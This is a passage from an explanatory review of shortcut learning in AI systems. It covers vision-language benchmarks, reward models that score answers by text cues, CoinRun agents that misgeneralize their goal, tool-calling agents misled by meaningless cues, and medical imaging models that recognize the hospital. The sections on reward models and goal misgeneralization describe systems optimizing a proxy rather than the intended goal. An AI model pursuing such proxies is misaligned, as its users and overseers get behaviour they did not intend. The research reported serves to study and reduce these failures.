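| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

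All fifteen models did worse than guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o's low score is a result of the selection, as with CLIP on CounterAnimal. But the selection did not use the other models' answers to those pictures, so their low scores show that many models choose the same wrong answers.

The size of the gap between SpuriVerse and ordinary questions is less informative, because the SpuriVerse questions all started as model errors, while the ordinary ones include many that are easy for every model. The 30-point filter also lets some chance results through. Each group has only ten pictures, so a model that gets half of all the pictures right and is unaffected by the cue would still show a difference that large about 13% of the time.

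Instructions in the prompt helped somewhat. Telling GPT-4o to look for misleading features and not rely on them raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still about the level of guessing. Telling it only to reason step by step raised the score to 25.0%.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two open models on some of the 124 shortcuts and tested them on the others:

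| Questions used for fine-tuning | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original misleading questions | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic misleading questions | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Synthetic misleading and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Qwen's 43-point gain is striking because the shortcuts in the test were new to it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. A simpler possible explanation is that they learned to avoid the obvious answer. This could work on new shortcuts too, because the most prominent cue points to a wrong answer in every misleading question. It would also make the models get more of the ordinary questions wrong, as both did.

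Qwen gained 43.2 points on misleading questions and lost 14.0 on ordinary ones, so its overall accuracy improves only if more than about a quarter of all questions are misleading. In the source tests, human reviewers confirmed that a misleading cue caused GPT-4o's error on only 194 of 55,911 questions (0.3%). Training Qwen on the smaller set of original questions gained ten points with no measurable loss on ordinary questions, but each test had only about 25 original questions, so a gain of that size is uncertain.

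### Shortcuts in the models that score answers

A language model can also learn a shortcut from its training signal. Developers often train a reward model on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives long answers high scores regardless of their quality, the language model will learn to write long answers.

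Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that score answers to questions about pictures. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on each of three public datasets and tested it on all three. It chose the better answer in 91.4% of pairs from the dataset it was trained on, but in 68.1% of pairs from the other two.

The reward models hardly used the pictures. When the researchers removed them at test time, average accuracy on the training source fell by only 2.8 points. The makers of one dataset, POVID, had produced the worse answers by inserting false details into good ones, so irrelevant description was a sign of a bad answer. The reward model trained on POVID scored 100% on held-out POVID pairs but as low as 47.8% on pairs from other datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

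Length is also a cue in these datasets, but its direction varies. The longer answer is better in 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V but only 31.5% in POVID. A reward model that learned from RLHF-V to prefer long answers would often be wrong on POVID. Length explains only part of the problem, since reward models trained on text alone stayed almost as accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test pairs.

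Their remedy is to train a second reward model on the text without the pictures. Pairs that this text-only model gets wrong are given more weight in training the main model, because the text cue fails on them. Accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. Unlike Just Train Twice, this method does not depend on when a network learns the shortcut, because the developer knows the shortcut is in the text and can train a model on text alone.

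*UNMASK* also found cues in text data, in a collection of answers for testing reward models called RewardBench2. This part of the study looked only at the data, so it does not show that any reward model uses the cues. Neither study tested the reward models that the largest AI companies use to train their systems.

### The agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and is trained to collect more reward. A shortcut here is behavior that earns reward in training but stops earning it when the environment changes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was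 always at the right end of the level.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Moving right and moving towards the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not determine which the agent learned. The star and moon pictures were ambiguous in the same way.

Langosco and colleagues separate this failure from a loss of competence. An agent that runs into an enemy or gets stuck under new conditions has lost a capability. The CoinRun agent kept its skills but applied them to the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. Both failures lower the reward, so the score alone cannot distinguish them. Their formal definition uses the agent's path *τ*, the sequence of states and actions, and compares two probabilities:

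*p*(*τ* | goal-directed) = Σ over goals *R* of *p*(*τ* | *R*) × *η*(*R*)

*p*(*τ* | not goal-directed) = Σ over fixed policies *d* of *p*(*τ* | *d*) × *η*(*d*)

Here *η* is the prior probability of each goal or policy, before the path is observed. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent receives low reward in the new environment and the first probability is higher on average, meaning that the pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour better than a policy without one. The distinction matters for safety because a competent agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent one, which fails by accident.

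The agents went for the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and raising that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the altered levels, without any reward there, also learned to pursue the coin.

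A little variety in the training data does not always prevent a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent still relied on the location unless the region was quite large. Similarly, networks trained on Waterbirds used the background despite the few counterexamples in the dataset.

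An agent can also learn to pursue a step towards the intended goal as if it were the goal. In one game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were worthless.

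### Cues for calling tools

Language-model agents can search the web or run code before they answer, and developers often use reinforcement learning to teach them when to do so. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the SpuriVerse researchers, tested whether such agents learn misleading cues for choosing a tool. The researchers trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, for which a search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code helps. They attached a meaningless cue to every factual question, such as a tag that looks like a web index entry.

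They then gave the agent each new mathematics problem twice, once with the cue and once without. The difference between the two search rates measures the effect of the cue, because the problems are the same and searching doesn't help solve them.

| Cue in training | Test problems | Search rate without cue | Search rate with cue | With cue, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
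| Web-index tag | DeepMath (harder) | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Instruction on answer format | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Instruction on answer format | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

The web-index tag raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 points but hardly changed accuracy, which was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. An agent can search needlessly, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so a test that checks only answers would miss this shortcut. The instruction on answer format reduced GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% without it to 81.6% with it.

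Attaching code-suggesting cues to the mathematics problems had little effect on the use of code for factual questions. The researchers attribute this to agents learning a shortcut only for a tool they have learned to use well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics barely improved. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers attached the code cues to the factual questions instead, the search rate on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 percentage points.

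If this explanation is right, agents become more prone to such shortcuts as they become more capable. The evidence is thin, because it comes mainly from comparing one task the agent learned with one it did not, and those tasks differ in other ways too. The researchers also trained only one agent per condition, which limits the evidence for their finding that the answer-format cue had a strong effect when at least 80% of the examples with the cue were factual questions and almost no effect at 70%.

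The remedy adds a penalty to the reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each tool call was necessary, and training subtracts 0.5 for every call that was not:

total reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

This almost eliminated the effect of the cues without lowering accuracy on the mathematics problems. But these problems never require a search, so an agent that had only learned to search less would have done equally well on them. The remedy also depends on a judge that can identify when a tool is needed. Like the group labels for Waterbirds, the judge supplies information that the ordinary reward lacks.

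Agents can also pick up misleading cues after training, from records of their own past work. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested four memory systems, which store an agent's earlier experiences and retrieve those that seem relevant. In one example from simulated household tasks, the agent goes to the microwave whenever a retrieved memory mentions one, even if the task doesn't involve heating anything. The open model Qwen3.6-27B completed 51.9% of these tasks without memory and 86.2% with the best memory system. The share of cases in which it followed a misleading pattern also rose, from 7–16% to 46–77%, depending on the type of pattern.

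Part of that increase is unavoidable, since an agent without memory cannot retrieve misleading memories. But the result shows that a large gain in ordinary accuracy can come with more reliance on shortcuts. The researchers reduced that reliance by changing how the systems encode and rank memories, and performance on the ordinary tasks stayed the same or improved.

### What newer models get right

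The strongest evidence for optimism would be a newer model that passes a shortcut test it could not have trained on, and SpuriVerse offers some support. OpenAI's two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, scored highest of the fifteen models on its synthetic questions. Across all fifteen, accuracy on these questions rises with accuracy on ordinary ones, as expected if robustness follows accuracy. The correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.79. It is only 0.17 on the original questions, but those were drawn from GPT-4o's own errors, which puts one of the best models at a disadvantage.

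A newly written test shows more recent progress. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected questions from students who had looked in October 2025 for problems that people find easy but the leading chatbots got wrong. The final set has 235 questions on topics such as counting, spatial reasoning and spelling. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.5 scored about 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 83%. The best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 74%, up from 61% for GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the same series.

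Some of this gain may be due to the selection. Chatbots' answers vary, so the same chatbot that failed a question in October might have answered it correctly on a second attempt. The improvement between versions of GLM is better evidence, because both versions faced the same questions under the same conditions. Questions about pictures remain harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67% on them and GPT-5.5 scored 59%, and no model exceeded 60% at counting objects in pictures. The test also covers failures of every kind, and a model can miscount objects without relying on a misleading cue.

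The direct evidence of shortcuts in frontier models is limited and somewhat old. SpuriVerse tested the leading models of early 2025 and found clear failures, but the GPT-4o results on sentence patterns could have other explanations. None of the experiments on reward models, tool calls and agent memory used a frontier model, and the CoinRun agents were small networks trained to play one game. The test in *Spurious Tool Use*, which gives a model the same question with and without a cue, would also work on a closed commercial agent, but the experimenter would have to guess which cues to try because companies do not publish the training data that would reveal them.

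## Whether medical imaging models hold up at a new hospital

Hospitals differ in their equipment, procedures and patients, so using a medical imaging model at a new hospital almost always involves a natural distribution shift. Errors can delay treatment. Researchers usually know which hospital produced each image, so they can compare accuracy across hospitals and sometimes identify the cue that caused a failure.

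### A pneumonia detector that recognized the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had tested X-ray models on images from hospitals other than those that supplied the training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital in Maryland, Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

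| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on one hospital's images did clearly worse at the other hospital. Neither had a statistically significant drop on the Indiana images, but those included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

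The 0.931 in the bottom row is far above the same network's score at either hospital alone. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with no information about the lungs, gives an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking.

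The network's fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognizes pneumonia. It scored higher in Indiana than within either training hospital, and higher there than the other two networks. This fits the view that more varied training data help, although the margin of error (0.745 to 0.885) includes the Mount Sinai network's score.

Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One strong cue was the metal marker that technicians place in the image to show left and right. Removing the marker would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

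Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each of two hospitals. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the sets differed in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
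|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The hospital plays the same role here as colour did in the digits task. The better the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the higher the network scored on images from the same two hospitals and the lower it scored on images from Indiana. The evidence for the rise is strong, but the fall is less certain because the margins of error in Indiana overlap. The networks also had different training data, so they are not a direct counterexample to the linear trend, which concerns models trained on the same data.

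A model trained and used at only one hospital can still learn shortcuts. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

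### COVID-19 detectors and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH hospital. Networks trained on it did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

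Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from the same dataset and poorly on the other dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the drop in performance. Performance fell as much with simpler networks, so network size was not responsible. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some images labeled positive could show normal-looking lungs, but counting only the images in which a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 made no difference either.

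They then looked for the cues in three steps:

1. They made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, image edges and the patient's shoulders.
2. They trained generative networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.
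3. They edited the suspected cues themselves and measured the change in the classifier's answer.

The third step gives the strongest evidence, because a saliency map only suggests that a cue matters. In one pair of images, exchanging the markers of a positive and a negative patient raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold for the negative patient and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appear in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

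Even the performance that remained at the new hospitals may have come partly from shortcuts. Networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sites, and the difference in patient positioning also appeared in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, though they inferred this share rather than measuring it.

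Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 image collections with networks built to detect differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, and neither in the other three, which medical professionals curated. But these networks would miss other shortcuts, such as a marker that gives away the diagnosis.

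### Repairs that worked only at the training hospital

Networks can also infer a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray and use them as evidence of disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods that correct for this still work elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections. The models covered combinations of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods with different settings.

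They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of the error most likely to delay treatment. For a disease, this rate is the share of patients with the disease whom the model misses. After ordinary training, the difference between age groups was up to 30 percentage points. Group DRO and a method that removes demographic information from the network's features could close this gap at the Boston hospital with little loss of AUC. Equalizing the error rates had other drawbacks, such as making the accuracy of predicted risks differ more between groups.

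At the other hospitals, overall performance followed the usual linear trend, but fairness often did not carry over. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak. The correlation ranged from 0.98 for fairness by age in detecting fluid around the lungs to −0.50 for fairness by sex and race combined in detecting collapsed lungs.

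One possible reason is that a model can reach equal error rates by balancing one dependence on age against another. That balance is lost if the new hospital's patients or scanners affect the two dependences differently. This would also explain why it worked better to select models whose features revealed the least about the demographic attribute. Yang and colleagues measured this by freezing each model's features and training a new layer to predict the attribute from them. The models that revealed the least were often the fairest at new sites. Developers can apply this rule without any data from the new hospital, though it will not always find the fairest model.

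### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which each laboratory cuts, stains and scans in its own way. Many new diagnostic systems start from a foundation model, a large network that is pretrained on millions of tissue images and turns each image into a list of features. If those features also encode which hospital an image came from, every classifier built on them can use the hospital as a shortcut.

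*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index to measure this. The calculation takes one image and finds the images with the most similar features. As *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) describes it, the index is then

robustness index = neighbours of the same tissue class / neighbours from the same hospital

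The index divides the number of nearest images that show the same class by the number that come from the same hospital. If 20 of the 25 nearest images share the class and 16 share the hospital, the index is 1.25, and the tissue matters more than the hospital. If 15 share the class and 20 share the hospital, the index is 0.75. Only one of the first ten models tested scored above 1. Classification errors were also not random, since models confused images with those of other classes from the same hospital.

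*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, extended the idea into a benchmark called PathoROB. It covers 28 classes of tissue from 34 medical centres, and none of the 20 foundation models tested on it was fully robust. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, a simple classifier could identify which hospital an image came from with 88–98% accuracy, using only the models' features. In one case, a classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in the training data.

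*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB. These scores are not directly comparable with those of the first ten models. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), and BIFOLD adds that models trained on more diverse data or on images with text reports did best. This is consistent with the case for larger and more varied data, but data size, data variety and model design all vary across these models, so their effects are hard to separate.

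Two methods reduced the errors without retraining the foundation model. Stain normalization adjusts image colours to a common standard, and batch correction adjusts the model's features to remove systematic differences between hospitals. Some of the drop in performance remained even when researchers combined the two.

Further training may help more. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) found that such fine-tuning raised the average index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366 and brought most scores close to 0.9. The models' ability to separate classes of tissue changed little. The gains were largest on Camelyon, the source of the tissue images on which equally accurate models had differed widely at a new hospital.

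The index describes how a model arranges its features, but a classifier trained on those features may or may not use the hospital information in them, so a higher index is not the same as effective robustness. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes an alternative measure, CRoMa, and reports that it closely tracks how much classifiers trained on a model's features rely on shortcuts. Independent measures are useful because Aignostics, a company that helped develop PathoROB, also uses the benchmark to promote its own foundation model.

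Direct tests of changed conditions have been more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* varied the staining and scanning of soft-tissue tumours in a controlled experiment. Several foundation models held up well, especially when the classifier's training data included a few slides with varied stains.

### Covering and editing X-rays

Newer systems write a whole radiology report instead of giving a score for each disease. The usual evaluation compares the report with a radiologist's, so a model can score well by mentioning common findings in fluent medical language. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models on X-rays with boxes marking where each finding is visible.

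One study covered parts of each image and compared the model's new report with the original. If the model still reports a finding after the visible evidence for it is covered, the study calls this a direct shortcut. If the model stops reporting a finding that is still visible when another disease is covered, this is a contextual shortcut. Shortcut use varied widely between models and datasets, and the models that wrote the best reports were not necessarily the best at using the right part of the image.

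Neither result is always an error. A disease can leave signs outside its box, and radiologists also use one finding to interpret another. A partly covered X-ray is also an unfamiliar kind of image, which may itself change the report. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by also covering an irrelevant region. It also swaps in other images, which can expose a model that answers from the name of the disease without using the X-ray.

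*RoentMod* (2025) adds a disease to an X-ray instead of covering one. If a model then becomes more confident about diseases that the edit did not add, it is probably relying on which diseases often occur together. Training on a mixture of real and edited images removed this shortcut and improved performance on new data. But each edited image was supposed to show only one disease, and the model developed a slight shortcut in the opposite direction, apparently treating one disease as evidence against others. The editing tool also often enlarged the heart without being instructed to, so edited images can introduce spurious features.

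### Checks for a hospital

The most direct check is to run the model on the hospital's own past images before using it. This matters most when local patients differ from those in the training data, as *The Case for Local AI Development* argues for X-ray systems that screen former miners in southern Africa for tuberculosis and silicosis. The hospital can also use these images to set its own alarm threshold. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold of their jointly trained network to catch 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, the network also flagged 77% of the images without pneumonia. On pooled test images from the training hospitals, it flagged only 29% of the images without pneumonia at a threshold that caught 95% of cases.

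A local test needs enough sick patients. Only 1% of the 3,807 images from Indiana showed pneumonia, so they gave only a rough estimate of accuracy. A local test can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. In the NIH data, many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A model that detects tubes could score well almost anywhere but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Reporting accuracy separately for patients without a tube would reveal this problem, but someone has to suspect the tube first. Covering or swapping parts of the image can help find such cues.

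Subgroup checks are necessary because good average accuracy can hide underdiagnosis in some groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found larger differences between groups for a leading chest X-ray model than for radiologists, and the model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients. These checks need even more data, because a group that makes up a tenth of the Indiana images would contain about four pneumonia cases, and each missed case would change its error rate by 25 percentage points. The checks can also miss failures outside the groups a hospital records. For example, the chest X-rays on which OODSelect reversed the trend did not form one simple group.

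After deployment, a hospital can monitor the images, the model's answers and the eventual diagnoses. A sudden change in image brightness or in the share of patients flagged may indicate a new scanner, but only confirmed diagnoses can show whether the model has become less accurate. Those diagnoses may be missing for the patients the model got wrong. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, the model flags 90 of them, and doctors order further tests only for flagged patients. The hospital's records will contain 90 confirmed cases, all caught by the model, and none of the ten it missed. To detect such misses, the hospital must also have doctors review a random sample of unflagged patients.
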